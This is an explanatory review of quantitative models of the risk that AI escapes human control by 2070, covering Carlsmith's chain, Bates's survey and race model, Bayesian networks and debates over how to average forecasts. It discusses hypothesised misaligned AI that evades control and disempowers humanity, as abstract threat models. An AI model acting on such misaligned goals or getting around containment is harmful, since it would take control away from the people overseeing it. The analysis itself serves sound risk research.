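- **The state of the world.** There must be a way to use an early, aligned AGI to prevent others from destroying the world. A leading organisation must know about it and have time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way.
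- **Technical research.** Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- **The organisation that gets there first.** Its staff must care about alignment, tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and keep the technology from leaking.

The full list has about 15 main items. A long list of necessary successes can mislead in the same way as a long chain of steps towards disaster. If each of 15 independent items had a 90 percent chance of going right, the risk would be 79 percent, and adding more items would raise it.

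Soares anticipated this objection and agreed that the items are correlated. A civilisation competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He also conceded that a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination. He was confident mainly because he believed humanity would not become much more competent about AI than it seemed to be about everything else. He put no probabilities on the individual items, so an analyst can't use the list as a model or tell which items contribute most to his 90 percent.

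Some readers pointed to gaps in the list. One noted that it assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which is one of the main points in dispute. Another asked what would happen if progress were slow or if warning shots led to a huge effort to prevent disaster. Either could let people survive without meeting every requirement.

### Muddling through

Carlsmith had made a similar point about the example with three conditions. Humanity might survive even with less than 20 years to prepare, and a fairly incompetent research community might solve an easy version of the problem. The result depends heavily on whether survival needs all three conditions, and he thought the probability of that was clearly below 100 percent.

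If meeting all three conditions guarantees survival, and humanity still has a 20 percent chance of surviving when at least one is not met, the overall risk falls from 77.5 to 62 percent. If that chance is 50 percent, the risk falls to 39 percent. A list of requirements for survival therefore overestimates the risk if it leaves out other ways to survive. Carlsmith's chain has the opposite problem, because it lists steps towards catastrophe and underestimates the risk by leaving out other routes.

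Bates challenged the critics to publish a model of their own. Arguments like Soares's seemed strong to Bates as philosophy, but they gave nobody a model to sample from. If the world is disjunctive, Bates argued, critics should draw the steps, put numbers on them and show that the result fits reality better, instead of saying that conjunctive models are biased. One reader answered that this is hard because the routes overlap. Adding their probabilities would count some futures twice, and the routes can't be treated as independent because the same careless company or failed technique might appear in several of them.

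### Using several structures

Another of Bates's critics proposed building several models, asking people how plausible they found each one, and averaging the results, weighted by plausibility. The critic didn't particularly like this method, but thought it would at least partly cancel the biases of different structures. A survey based only on Carlsmith's chain would keep the chain's bias towards low estimates, and one based only on a list of necessary successes would probably give a figure that is far too high.

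A weighted average of Carlsmith's 5 percent and the 77.5 percent from the three-condition example illustrates how much the weights matter. With 80 percent of the weight on the chain, the average is 19.5 percent. With 70 percent, it is almost 27 percent. A ten-point change in the weights therefore moves the result by more than Carlsmith's entire estimate. Bates thought that work on structure was valuable but might not raise the answer to the prize question. For instance, a new structure that made deliberate misuse more likely could reduce the probability left for a catastrophe from AI that escapes control.

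The PIBBSS fellows who discussed the MTAIR model thought Carlsmith's chain was biased towards optimism, but they advised against replacing it with a pessimistic model in which survival needs everything to go right. They suggested splitting the third premise into two questions: whether somebody builds misaligned systems, and how hard it is to build aligned ones. The model could then represent worlds that contain both kinds of system.

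Soares preferred fewer premises, though he didn't think shortening the chain would be enough. Carlsmith sketched a version with just two questions: whether AGI will arrive by 2070 and, if it does, how likely MIRI's researchers are to be right about the chance of doom. This avoids a long chain, but it replaces the separate judgements about incentives, alignment and containment with a judgement about how far to trust one group of experts.

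## Prize entries and later models that changed the structure

In 2023 Bates tried to improve on the Carlsmith chain in a second essay, written for Open Philanthropy's contest. Analysts already had many ways to estimate an AI risk model's inputs, such as surveys, prediction markets and comparisons with the brain, but Bates thought they had paid too little attention to the model's structure. Bates wanted to show how much a single unexamined assumption in Carlsmith's structure could matter.

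### A race between catastrophe and alignment

The assumption concerns time. The Carlsmith model asks whether each step happens, but not how long it takes. Bates compares it to a hurdler running alone, who gets to press a button that destroys humanity after clearing every hurdle. In reality something else might happen first. A nuclear war could wipe us out before an AI does, or researchers could solve alignment while the AI is still a few hurdles from the end. Bates therefore turned the chain into a "Race to End Humanity" with three runners:

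- **Out-of-control AI** has to get through Carlsmith's steps. Bates assumes that somebody invents AGI by 2070, as the contest question did.
- **Alignment** means a solution so complete that the risk from out-of-control AI drops to zero. It arrives all at once.
- **Unrelated catastrophe** covers permanent totalitarian rule, which could begin at any time, and extinction from causes other than AI, which the model counts only after AGI exists. It also includes cases where people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe.

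Each box in the diagram represents an event with a probability, and each arrow represents a number of years. The computer samples the timings from a survey Bates ran in 2022, calculates which of the competing outcomes occur and when, and records the earliest as the result. It repeats this thousands of times.

Bates sampled only the timings and fixed the probability of each step at its mean, so his model does not use the geometric mean of odds that produced the first essay's 1.6 percent. When timing is left out, the model gives a 9.8 percent risk from out-of-control AI, almost the same as the arithmetic mean of the first essay's synthetic estimates. Including timing lowers the risk to 6.7 percent.

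The estimated risk falls because respondents disagree about dates, so alignment is sometimes solved in time. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one happened, between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and a solution to alignment in 2060. A model that used only these medians would always have alignment solved slightly too late.

Suppose three people date the catastrophe to 2045, 2055 and 2065, and the solution to alignment to 2050, 2060 and never. The median date is 2055 for the catastrophe and 2060 for the solution, so by the medians the solution comes too late. But if the computer pairs the dates at random, the solution comes first in three of the nine equally likely pairs. The 2050 solution precedes the catastrophes of 2055 and 2065, and the 2060 solution precedes the one of 2065. In this made-up case, a risk of 9.8 percent would fall to about 6.5 percent.

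The MTAIR researchers' rule that wider distributions leave the mean unchanged doesn't apply to the timings, because the model compares dates instead of multiplying them. Uncertainty about the timings can therefore lower the expected risk. It could also raise it if the median dates had put alignment slightly ahead.

### How far the race can be trusted

About 20 percent of respondents gave a date for alignment strictly before their date for catastrophe, but among those who thought a solution was possible within a century, the share was 65 percent. These figures imply that only about three in ten expected a solution within a century. Bates treated a missing date as a belief that alignment would never happen, which some respondents' comments supported. But anyone who left the question blank because they had no idea also counts as certain that alignment is impossible, which makes the estimated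 risk too high.

A larger error may run in the other direction. A respondent who gave a low probability that AI would permanently disempower humanity may already have been thinking of a timely solution to alignment. The race then counts that person's optimism twice. Bates tried to separate trivially easy alignment, which stays in the AI runner's track, from alignment that is hard but possible, though respondents may not have made the same distinction.

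Not all of the 3.1-point drop is good news. Bates says that quite a lot of it comes from other disasters, such as nuclear war and totalitarianism, happening before an AI disaster does.

In the sensitivity analysis, moving the date of invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk from out-of-control AI, because alignment researchers had longer to work. Bates calculated that each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, but doubted that the model was sophisticated enough to support such a precise claim. Delay has much less effect if catastrophe comes early, because other outcomes have less time to happen first.

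Another version gave people a second way to stop the AI runner, which was to develop a test that shows whether a system is aligned before anyone exposes it to high-risk inputs. Such a test might persuade governments to ban unsafe systems while they still can. Adding this option moved a significant share of the probability from catastrophe to alignment. Bates guessed that a plausible model with several stages of alignment could halve the risk again.

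Bates did not claim that the race model was simply better than Carlsmith's chain. Alignment might be limited by money or expertise rather than time, and governments might change their spending on it as the danger becomes clearer. The race model could be wrong about both matters, while the chain leaves them out. Bates thought the extra detail was worthwhile for a question with a 2070 deadline, but admitted that textbooks rightly advise against forcing time into this kind of model.

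### Means, motive and opportunity

*AI X Risk Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants* replaced the chain with a Bayesian network. It was an entry for the Future Fund's prize, posted on November 1, 2022 (TD_Pilditch, 2022, *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*). TD_Pilditch specialises in modelling complex inferences and claims no expertise in AI.

The network treats a catastrophe like a murder case. An AGI needs a motive (misaligned goals), an opportunity (a way around human control) and the means (enough power). Somebody must also build it, and people usually need an incentive to deploy it. These depend on five starting questions:

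| Starting question | Probability for 2070 |
|---|---|
| Is it feasible and affordable to build an AGI? | 65% |
| Is there a viable design? | 65% |
| Are the AGI's dangerous features hidden from the people deploying it? | 50% |
| Do those people understand the surrounding system too poorly to spot trouble? | 40% |
| Does that system give an AGI enough "levers" to cause a catastrophe? | 20% |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The program draws 10,000 sets of inputs for each date and runs the network on every set.

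In the network, people can respond to danger, which they can't do in a chain. If an AGI's dangerous features are hidden, there is an 80 percent chance of an incentive to deploy it, Carlsmith's figure. If people can see that it has misaligned goals and that they can't control it, the chance drops to 1 percent. With the central values, more than nine in ten of the catastrophes in this model therefore involve dangers that people failed to notice. If the incentive stayed at 80 percent whatever people knew, the risk given AGI would be about 8 percent instead of about 5.

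The full simulation gives a risk of 5.32 percent by 2070, assuming somebody has built an AGI, with a standard deviation of 3.42 points. The mean is below the prize's 7 percent threshold, but a value one standard deviation higher is above it. The author reported both figures and left the judges to choose between them. The 2070 cut-off also lowers the estimate, because the prize question allowed the catastrophe to come later. For 2100, the network gives 11.22 percent, with a standard deviation of 6.86 points.

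The result depends mostly on the author's own estimate of 20 percent for the last starting question. It is nearly proportional to that estimate, so 40 percent would raise the 2070 risk to roughly 11 percent. The author saw arguments for both higher and lower estimates and recommended more research.

Carlsmith's 65 percent covered both conditions together, but the network applies it to each separately, which gives a joint probability of only 42 percent. This helps explain why the risk without assuming AGI is just 1.68 percent. It does not affect the prize figure, which assumes that AGI has been built and therefore that both conditions are true.

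The network also needs about 30 nonzero probabilities, compared with Carlsmith's six. Sixteen of them describe the incentive, and the author calls the ones for visible dangers speculative. In a later note, TD_Pilditch said that several inputs, especially the feasibility of building an AGI, had probably risen since 2022 because of the rapid development of GPT models. Bates's dates are also from 2022 and may be too late for the same reason.

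### Spending, corruption and a million draws

*Game of AGI*, a program by crizCraig, starts from how much people spend on AI safety and who controls the technology. Users enter a mean and standard deviation for each input, and the program draws a million samples from normal distributions.

For each sample, the program first estimates the chance that the organisations controlling AGI are corrupt. If only one organisation has it, corruption is almost certain. With two, the chance falls to about 5 percent, and oversight and potential whistleblowers reduce it further. If the organisations are corrupt, safety work counts for nothing. Otherwise, the risk is

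(1 − *d*) × (1 − *a* × *s*)

where *d* is the chance that AGI is safe by default, *a* is the chance that researchers solve alignment, and *s* is safety spending as a share of the ideal amount.

The default inputs are 95 percent for *d*, 80 percent for *a*, and annual spending of $10 million on safety and $100 billion on AI as a whole. Ideal safety spending is 1 percent of AI spending, or $1 billion, so *s* is 1 percent. Leaving oversight aside, the central values give a risk of 4.96 percent if the organisations are honest and 5 percent if they are corrupt. Spending and corruption therefore hardly affect the result, which comes almost entirely from the assumption that AGI is 95 percent likely to be safe anyway.

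The normal distribution is also a problem because, with a mean of 95 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points, about 31 percent of draws for *d* exceed 100 percent. The program resets these to 100 percent, which lowers the average value of *d* and raises the average risk to about 7 percent. The default inputs can't produce a higher average, so the 42 percent risk mentioned in a comment at the end of the code must come from other inputs or another version of the program.

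According to the program's description, normal distributions are a poor fit for probabilities. The description also lists other simplifications: the inputs are independent, nothing changes over time, and corruption counts as an existential risk. Including corruption makes the output combine human abuse of power with loss of control, which were separate in the prize question.

There is no sign that *Game of AGI* was a prize entry. Its description doesn't mention the prize, and neither EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) nor LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) lists it. However, both lists are incomplete, since they omit Michael Cohen's *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an entry that assigns credences to six assumptions.

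### Loss of control beside other catastrophes

Another entry for Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest started with every kind of catastrophe that AGI might cause and estimated what share involves loss of control. This was meant to keep the estimates consistent, because the shares have to add up to 100 percent. The entry shows the result in a Sankey diagram, where the width of each band represents its probability.

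The entrants put the chance of an AGI-related catastrophe at 26 percent, given AGI by 2070. They then divided the catastrophes by how intense competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system dominates, and whether AGI is misaligned. For example, they gave intense competition 60 percent, then a fast takeoff 50 percent, a single dominant system 60 percent and misalignment 70 percent, so that path accounts for 12.6 percent of the catastrophes. For each of the 16 paths, they also estimated how often the cause would be loss of control and how often humanity could recover.

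| Cause | Humanity recovers | Humanity does not recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 3.3% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| Anything else involving AGI | 10.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% |
| **Total** | **14.3%** | **11.7%** | **26.0%** |

The entrants put the answer to the contest question at 5.7 percent. Some totals differ slightly because of rounding. They concluded that other dangers, such as people using an obedient AGI to engineer a pandemic, deserve about as much attention as loss of control.

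Halving their 26 percent would halve every figure in the table. The estimate comes from forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that did not assume AGI would arrive, and the entrants adjusted for this using Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2070. They said the forecasts were very uncertain, but they used point estimates throughout, so the result doesn't reflect that uncertainty.

The split between causes is also largely a matter of judgement. By the entrants' figures, about 64 percent of the catastrophes happen in worlds with misaligned AGI, but they attribute only 35 percent to loss of control. One commenter doubted that an AI-made pandemic would differ much from the pandemics we already prepare for, and pointed out that the analysis ignored cybersecurity. The entrants replied that they had relied on published literature and should have spoken to at least a few researchers.

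### Counting the rivals

A short entry for the Future Fund's prize, which LessWrong dates to September 24, 2022, also compared AI with other dangers. It listed 29 other ways for humanity to end, from asteroids and nuclear war to bulletproof dinosaurs, and tried to calculate an upper limit on the risk from misaligned AI:

1. Humanity has a 30 percent chance of avoiding every such catastrophe, which leaves 70 percent.
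2. Half of that belongs to dangers nobody has thought of, which leaves 35 percent for misaligned AI and the listed rivals.
3. Nobody can be more than 80 percent sure that misaligned AI is more likely than any particular rival. On average, then, at least 20 percent of the 29 rivals, or 5.8, are as likely as AI or more so. (The entry multiplies by 0.8 here, but its answer of 5.8 requires 0.2.)
4. Misaligned AI can therefore have at most one share in 6.8 of the 35 percent, which is about 5 percent.

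The limit depends on how many rivals are listed. Super-viruses, super-bacteria and super-fungi count as three, but they could just as well count as one. The same calculation gives about 12 percent with 10 rivals and about 3 percent with 58.

The third step has a deeper problem, because the 29 comparisons all depend on how dangerous AI is. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that misaligned AI is more likely than every rival and a 20 percent chance that it is less likely than all of them. Each comparison then has the 80 percent confidence that the entry allows. But in the first case AI could account for the whole 35 percent, so the average limit is about 28 percent, not 5 percent.

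### Models since 2023

A later model, built as a project for an AI safety course, also uses Monte Carlo simulation but has no chain. It adds up weighted scores for an AI's dangerous capabilities (*D*) and for the measures that protect against them (*R*), then converts the difference into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

risk = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*D* − *R* − *T*)))

Here *T* is the level at which the risk starts to rise quickly, and *k* sets how steeply it rises. The modeller took the capability scores from Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 1.0, a model now long out of date, and personally chose the scores for protective measures. Over 10,000 draws, the median chance of losing control was about 1 in 60 million. With higher capability scores and the same protection scores, the median was 14.5 percent, and half of the results fell between about 9 and 23 percent.

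That change multiplies the odds by about ten million. There is no record of past losses of control from which to estimate how steep the curve should be. The model can therefore illustrate the effect of capabilities outrunning protection, but its percentages have little meaning. The modeller called the subjective inputs the biggest limitation and suggested using Bayesian networks to connect particular capabilities with the measures meant to contain them.

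Researchers have since used such networks for narrower questions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents each attack scenario as a network and samples the results. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that networks suit rare disasters because they don't require a history of similar events. Both concern people misusing AI, so neither estimates the chance of a takeover.

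*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that researchers can update a network as evidence arrives from capability tests, simulated attacks and real incidents. Updating is easier for cyberattacks, which happen often, than for a takeover. The workshop report also warns that large networks become hard to compute and need too many probabilities. Meyer's AMTAIR could save labour, but it doesn't supply new evidence for the probabilities.

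A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no model that chains together the probabilities of steps leading to a takeover and reports a distribution for their joint probability. One may have appeared elsewhere. The models with published results for loss of control rely mainly on opinions from 2022 and 2023.

| Model | Structure | Treatment of uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bates's race | Three runners, and the first to finish decides the outcome | Samples dates from a survey and fixes the other probabilities | 6.7% risk from out-of-control AI, against 9.8% without time |
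| *AI X Risk Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants* | Bayesian network with 11 questions | 10,000 draws for each date | 5.32% by 2070 given AGI, with a standard deviation of 3.42 points |
| *Game of AGI* | Formula based on default safety, spending and corruption | A million draws from normal distributions | At most about 7% on average with the default inputs, including human corruption |
| Sankey model | Tree with 16 paths, divided by cause and chance of recovery | Point estimates | 5.7% for permanent catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI |
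| Counting bound | Misaligned AI shares a fixed total with 29 rivals | Point estimates | At most about 5% |
| Capabilities against protection | Two weighted scores and an S-shaped curve | 10,000 draws from ranges | Median of 1 in 60 million, or 14.5% with stronger AI |

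## Which average counts as the probability of catastrophe

Bates's 5,000 synthetic estimates average about 1.6 percent by the geometric mean of odds and about 9.65 percent by the arithmetic mean. Both figures use the same 42 people's answers, so the choice between them depends on what the average is for, not on knowing more about AI.

You might average probabilities to pool several forecasters' answers to the same question, or to decide whether to take a bet when you have heard everyone out and still find a range of values believable. The best arguments for the geometric mean of odds are about pooling, while the best arguments against Bates's 1.6 percent are about betting.

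### Pooling other people's forecasts

Bates relied on the researcher Jaime Sevilla, who recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default way to pool forecasts, partly because of its track record. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds predicted the outcomes better than the arithmetic mean or the median. A version that pushes the pooled odds further from even odds did better still.

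A reader of Sevilla's work ran a similar test on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

| Way of pooling | Score with more weight on recent forecasts | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
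| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.138 |

The geometric mean of odds performs best in both columns, but the choice of weights matters more than the choice of average. The arithmetic mean with recency weights does better than the geometric mean without them. Bates gave every respondent equal weight and had no track records to use.

Sevilla also likes that this average gives the same result whether forecasters update on evidence before or after their forecasts are pooled. Suppose two forecasters give an event 10 and 50 percent, which are odds of 1/9 and 1. The geometric mean of the odds is 1/3, or 25 percent. If both agree that some news should triple the odds, the pooled odds rise to 1, or 50 percent. If the forecasters update first, they move to 25 and 75 percent, and pooling those also gives 50 percent. The arithmetic mean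 gives 56 percent when pooling comes first and 50 percent when updating does. Sevilla points out that the geometric mean of odds is the only method that avoids this problem while treating all the forecasters alike.

Extreme forecasts move the geometric mean of odds much more than the arithmetic mean. Sevilla counts this as an advantage of the geometric mean, because an extreme forecaster may be an insider with better information.

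That sensitivity helps only if the extreme forecaster is well informed. In a pool of twelve, replacing one answer of 2 percent with Thorstad's 0.00002 percent would divide the pooled odds by about 2.6 but lower the arithmetic mean by less than 0.2 percentage points. Sevilla recommends removing badly calibrated outliers, or using the median if that isn't possible. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers for each link, the geometric mean rose from 1.6 percent to around 7 percent.

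Sevilla makes another exception for models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions, such as AGI coming from today's kind of neural network in one model and from brain emulation in another. For these, Sevilla recommends the arithmetic mean, with each forecast weighted by the probability of its assumption. This exception seems to cover Bates's own interpretation of the simulation. If each synthetic estimate describes a world we might live in, the worlds exclude one another, and the arithmetic mean is the right average under Sevilla's rule.

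Nearly every synthetic estimate combines answers from several people, so nobody made it as a forecast. This weakens a reply Bates could give, that the synthetic estimates are forecasts rather than worlds. Respondents also forecast the overall risk directly, and the geometric mean of odds for those forecasts is 23.2 percent. Multiplying each person's own six answers and pooling the products gives about 2.3 percent. A pooling method's track record is no guide to which of these to pool, and the choice changes the answer tenfold.

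### Objections to a single rule

Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, objected to using the geometric mean of odds everywhere. Suppose you can have something worth 10 for certain, or gamble on something worth 500. One expert puts the chance of winning at 10 percent and another at 0.1 percent. The arithmetic mean is 5.05 percent, so the gamble is worth about 25 and you should take it. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1 percent, which makes the gamble worth only about 5.

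If the second expert instead says 0.0000001 percent, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls so far that you should refuse the gamble even if the prize were a thousand times larger. Ord thought this was crazy, because the first expert might still be right.

Ord also gave a case in which the geometric mean does better than the arithmetic mean. Two experts put an institution's annual chance of failing at 10 percent and 0.1 percent, and you want to know how long it will last. Their figures imply expected lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505. Averaging the probabilities first gives about 20 years with the arithmetic mean and about 100 with the geometric mean. Ord thought it better to calculate the lifespan under each forecast and average the lifespans than to use either mean of the probabilities.

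In Ord's last example, every kind of average gives the wrong answer. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the king wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third has a 50 percent chance of winning. Their answers imply that neither has the king, so the third player is certain to win. To pool forecasts correctly, you need to know how the forecasters' information overlaps as well as their numbers.

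Sevilla accepted much of this. He still preferred the geometric mean of odds for experts who have already weighed all the arguments, but said his evidence did not show exactly when it was better.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* goes further and rejects averaging log odds, the geometric method, even as a rough rule. In its main example, exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give a different event 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5 percent, so the total is 97.5 percent instead of 100. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third.

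Scaling the three results up until they add to 100 percent, as one reader suggested, makes the probability of the first event depend on whether anyone asked the experts about the other two. This could matter for AI risk, where one analyst may ask only about loss of control while another divides the future into loss of control, misuse and no catastrophe.

The arithmetic mean can also give implausible results. Another reader imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. Their arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make most lottery tickets worth more than they cost. The geometric mean of their odds is about 1 in 20 million. A third reader simulated experts who all follow the same developments but stop at different, unknown times. The more extreme forecasts tend to come from experts who stopped later and know more,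 and the geometric mean of odds did better than the arithmetic mean across a wide range of settings.

These examples make a universal rule hard to defend. Someone who thinks one of the experts is right, but can't tell which, should use the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is more suitable when experts give extreme answers because they have better information. We can't tell from Bates's survey which description fits the respondents.

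### The price of a bet

The Future Fund's question narrows the choice because Beckstead defined the fund's probabilities as fair betting odds. At 15 percent, a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens is worth $15 to the fund. (Nobody could collect on such a ticket, of course, so the bet is only a way to define the number.)

If you think the risk could be any of several values, your expected gain from the ticket is the average of your expected gains under each value. The expected payout is proportional to the probability, so the fair price depends only on the arithmetic mean.

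Ross Rheingans-Yoo illustrated this point in a reply to Bates, using a bet on two coins. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2 or 98 percent of the time, and you think the two rates are equally likely. You win $80 if both coins land heads and lose $20 otherwise.

The chance of winning is either 1 or 49 percent, with a mean of 25 percent. The bet is worth taking, because the expected gain is $5. If you played 100 times, with a newly chosen second coin each time, you would expect to win 25 times and finish $500 ahead. The geometric mean of odds is about 9 percent. (Rheingans-Yoo wrote 9.85, which is the odds before conversion to a probability.) Someone who used 9 percent would refuse the bet, because it would appear to lose about $11 each time.

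In his first example, the second coin landed heads either 1 or 99 percent of the time, and he took the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is just under 10 percent. The example failed because, as another reader pointed out, the geometric mean of *odds* gives 50 percent, the right answer. The later example works because its two possible chances, 1 and 49 percent, are not symmetrical around 50 percent. Most of Bates's synthetic estimates are small, so they are not symmetrical around 50 percent either.

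Bates suggested in a footnote that a bet scored by the Brier rule might favour the geometric mean, then withdrew the suggestion. Such a bet also favours the arithmetic mean. In the coin example, the arithmetic mean of 25 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.188, which is better than the 0.213 for the geometric mean of 9 percent. This doesn't contradict the Metaculus results, because the two possible chances in the coin example are a complete list with known weights, whereas each Metaculus forecast is a partial report from somebody who may know things the others don't.

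Rheingans-Yoo agreed that the geometric mean is reasonable for pooling, and combined the two methods in a recipe:

1. Pool the experts' raw estimates for each link with the geometric mean of odds.
2. Work out the result using distributions for all the links, to allow for the uncertainty that remains.
3. Take the arithmetic mean of the resulting distribution of probabilities.
4. Act on that mean.

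He thought the prize question asked for the number in step 3. Bates's calculation instead draws from the raw answers and uses the geometric mean only at the end.

The recipe also gives more than one figure for Bates's survey. The result is 18.7 percent if you treat the pooled links as exact, and about 9.7 percent if you keep the respondents' full disagreement as your own uncertainty. Someone who thought pooling had removed part of the uncertainty would probably end up in between. All of these figures are above the fund's 7 percent threshold, and the highest is also above its starting point of 15 percent.

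The simulation's arithmetic mean of 9.65 percent should be compared with the fund's 15 percent estimate, because Bates's survey and the prize question both take the arrival of AGI as given. Adopting the mean would lower the fund's estimate by about a third. Rheingans-Yoo considered the mean to be in line with what the fund already believed because he mistakenly compared it with 9 percent, which is 15 percent multiplied by the fund's 60 percent chance of AGI by 2100.

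The coin bet shows what to do with a distribution of your own beliefs, but not that anyone should adopt Bates's distribution. One reader doubted that the fund had reached its 15 percent by deferring to "random rationalists". If that reader is right, better statistics on a survey of them would be unlikely to change the fund's estimate.

### A minimum implied by the simulation

Another reader pointed out that the essay's own results put a 7.6 percent chance on a world where the risk is above 35 percent. Those worlds alone must contribute more than 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 percent, to the overall probability of catastrophe, so the overall probability can't be 1.6 percent.

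The other results raise the minimum. About 13 percent of the synthetic estimates are between 3 and 7 percent, which adds at least 0.4 percentage points. Roughly 29 percent are between 7 and 35 percent, which adds at least 2 more. The total is therefore at least about 5 percent, well above the 3 percent threshold for the largest prize.

This argument relies on the rule that the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is, and not on any view about forecasting or betting. It also assumes that the shares of synthetic estimates are the chances of living in different worlds. Bates could reject this assumption only by giving up the essay's main claim, that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent, because that claim relies on it too.

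Bates replied to the reader that most respondents' answers were too high because they gave single numbers and left out their uncertainty. That doesn't remove the problem, because the 7.6 percent comes from the simulation, which already includes the correction Bates wanted.

### Bates's defence

Bates agreed that the choice between the two means was "basically the crux" of whether the essay should change the fund's betting odds. Bates weakly preferred the geometric mean but knew of no principled reason to favour either one here. Bates suggested that the synthetic estimates might still be enough like forecasts for the geometric mean to suit them, or that the processing might have made them more like outcomes, in which case the arithmetic mean would be better.

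Bates also noted that Beckstead had told applicants they need not share the fund's conception of probability. They could argue in other terms, but the large prizes still depended on changing the fund's own betting odds. An entrant who reached 1.6 percent using a different definition of probability would not have given the fund a reason to accept a different price for the ticket.

Bates's more basic reply was that any single number hides the distribution. In the essay's example, some people have one leg or none, so the average person has slightly fewer than two, but a clothes shop that ordered trousers with 1.97 legs would sell none. Bates said that a new way of averaging would be little more than "mathematical sophistry" if the essay offered nothing else, and wanted the fund to focus less on summary figures in general.

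An average can describe every individual case poorly, as in the trousers example, and still be a fair price for a bet. Neither version of Rheingans-Yoo's second coin gives a 25 percent chance of winning, yet 25 percent is the right figure for someone who has to bet without knowing which version it is. He deliberately left out the possibility of finding out before betting, which he said could be worth a lot.

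## Whether the links vary together

Bates's 1.6 percent and 9.65 percent both come from drawing each link's probability separately. This assumes that a person's pessimism about one link does not predict their answers about the others.

It would be surprising if the links varied independently, because people who think about AI risk tend to have an overall outlook that affects each estimate. For example, when Soares revised Carlsmith's three-premise version, he raised all three probabilities. Bates warned in the essay that correlated links could break the method, and later told a commenter that this was the strongest argument against it.

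### Answers and events

Correlation between people's answers is different from dependence between the events. If alignment is hard, containment may well be hard too, but the Carlsmith model already allows for that because each link is conditional on the earlier ones. Carlsmith's 40 percent for containment applies to a world where safe systems are hard to build and dangerous ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage. His product therefore needs no further correction for one step making the next more likely.

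The simulation assumes that people's estimates for different links vary independently. Bates gives the example of brain emulation, which might make alignment easy. A single forecaster can account for this by averaging over the possible routes to AGI when estimating the alignment link. But two forecasters who disagree about emulation may give different estimates for several links for that one reason. Drawing each link separately can then combine estimates based on conflicting views of emulation.

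### Aida and Bjorn

The commenter invented two forecasters, whom we trust equally, to show how much this can matter. Aida gives each of six links a probability of 10 percent, so her joint probability is one in a million. Bjorn gives each link 99 percent, so his is about 94 percent.

If one of them is right about every link and we can't tell which, the risk is the average of their joint probabilities, about 47 percent. If we instead mix their answers independently for each link, each link averages 54.5 percent, and the mean estimate of the risk is 54.5 percent to the sixth power, or 2.6 percent.

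The commenter contrasted 47 percent with 0.4 percent, the geometric mean of odds for the two forecasters' totals, and treated taking this mean as much the same thing as mixing. They are separate choices, and each lowers the result.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's answers kept together | 47% | 0.4% |
| Answers mixed independently | 2.6% | 0.1% |

About 78 percent of the mixed estimates take two to four answers from each forecaster. In these estimates, Aida is right about some steps and Bjorn about the others, and chance decides which. Only one estimate in 64 uses Bjorn's answer for every step, but those estimates account for more than half of the 2.6 percent.

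The commenter thought that such consistent disagreement probably came from different models of the world. We should therefore trust Bjorn less about the other five steps if he is wrong about the first, and more if the first step happens. In the second case, our probability for the next step should rise from 54.5 to about 91 percent. Multiplying six probabilities of 54.5 percent leaves out this update, which is the mistake Yudkowsky described in the multiple stage fallacy.

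Bates still thought 0.4 percent was the better summary, because the arithmetic mean would hardly change if Aida's answer were 1 percent instead of one in a million. But that argument is about which average to use, and gives no reason to think that Aida's answers are unrelated to one another.

### What happens when two links move together

In the earlier two-link example, each link is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, and the mean joint probability is 25 percent. If the links are always both high or both low, the joint probability is either 81 or 1 percent, so the mean rises to 41 percent. By the covariance identity, the extra 16 points are the covariance. Both links are always 40 points from their averages in the same direction, and 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.16.

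If one link is instead high whenever the other is low, every joint probability is 9 percent, and so is the mean. Each link has the same distribution in all three cases, so you can't choose between 9, 25 and 41 percent by studying the links one at a time.

Correlation also affects Bates's claim that we probably live in a low-risk world. Suppose again that one answer in ten to each question is below 10 percent. With independent draws, 47 percent of six-link estimates contain at least one such answer. If the same tenth of respondents gave all the low answers, only 10 percent of estimates would.

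### Respondents' own products

A reader suggested a test, which Bates ran. If people's answers to different questions are unrelated, multiplying six answers from six people should produce the same distribution as multiplying one person's six answers.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic estimates | about 9.6% | about 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own product | about 17.3% | about 2.3% |

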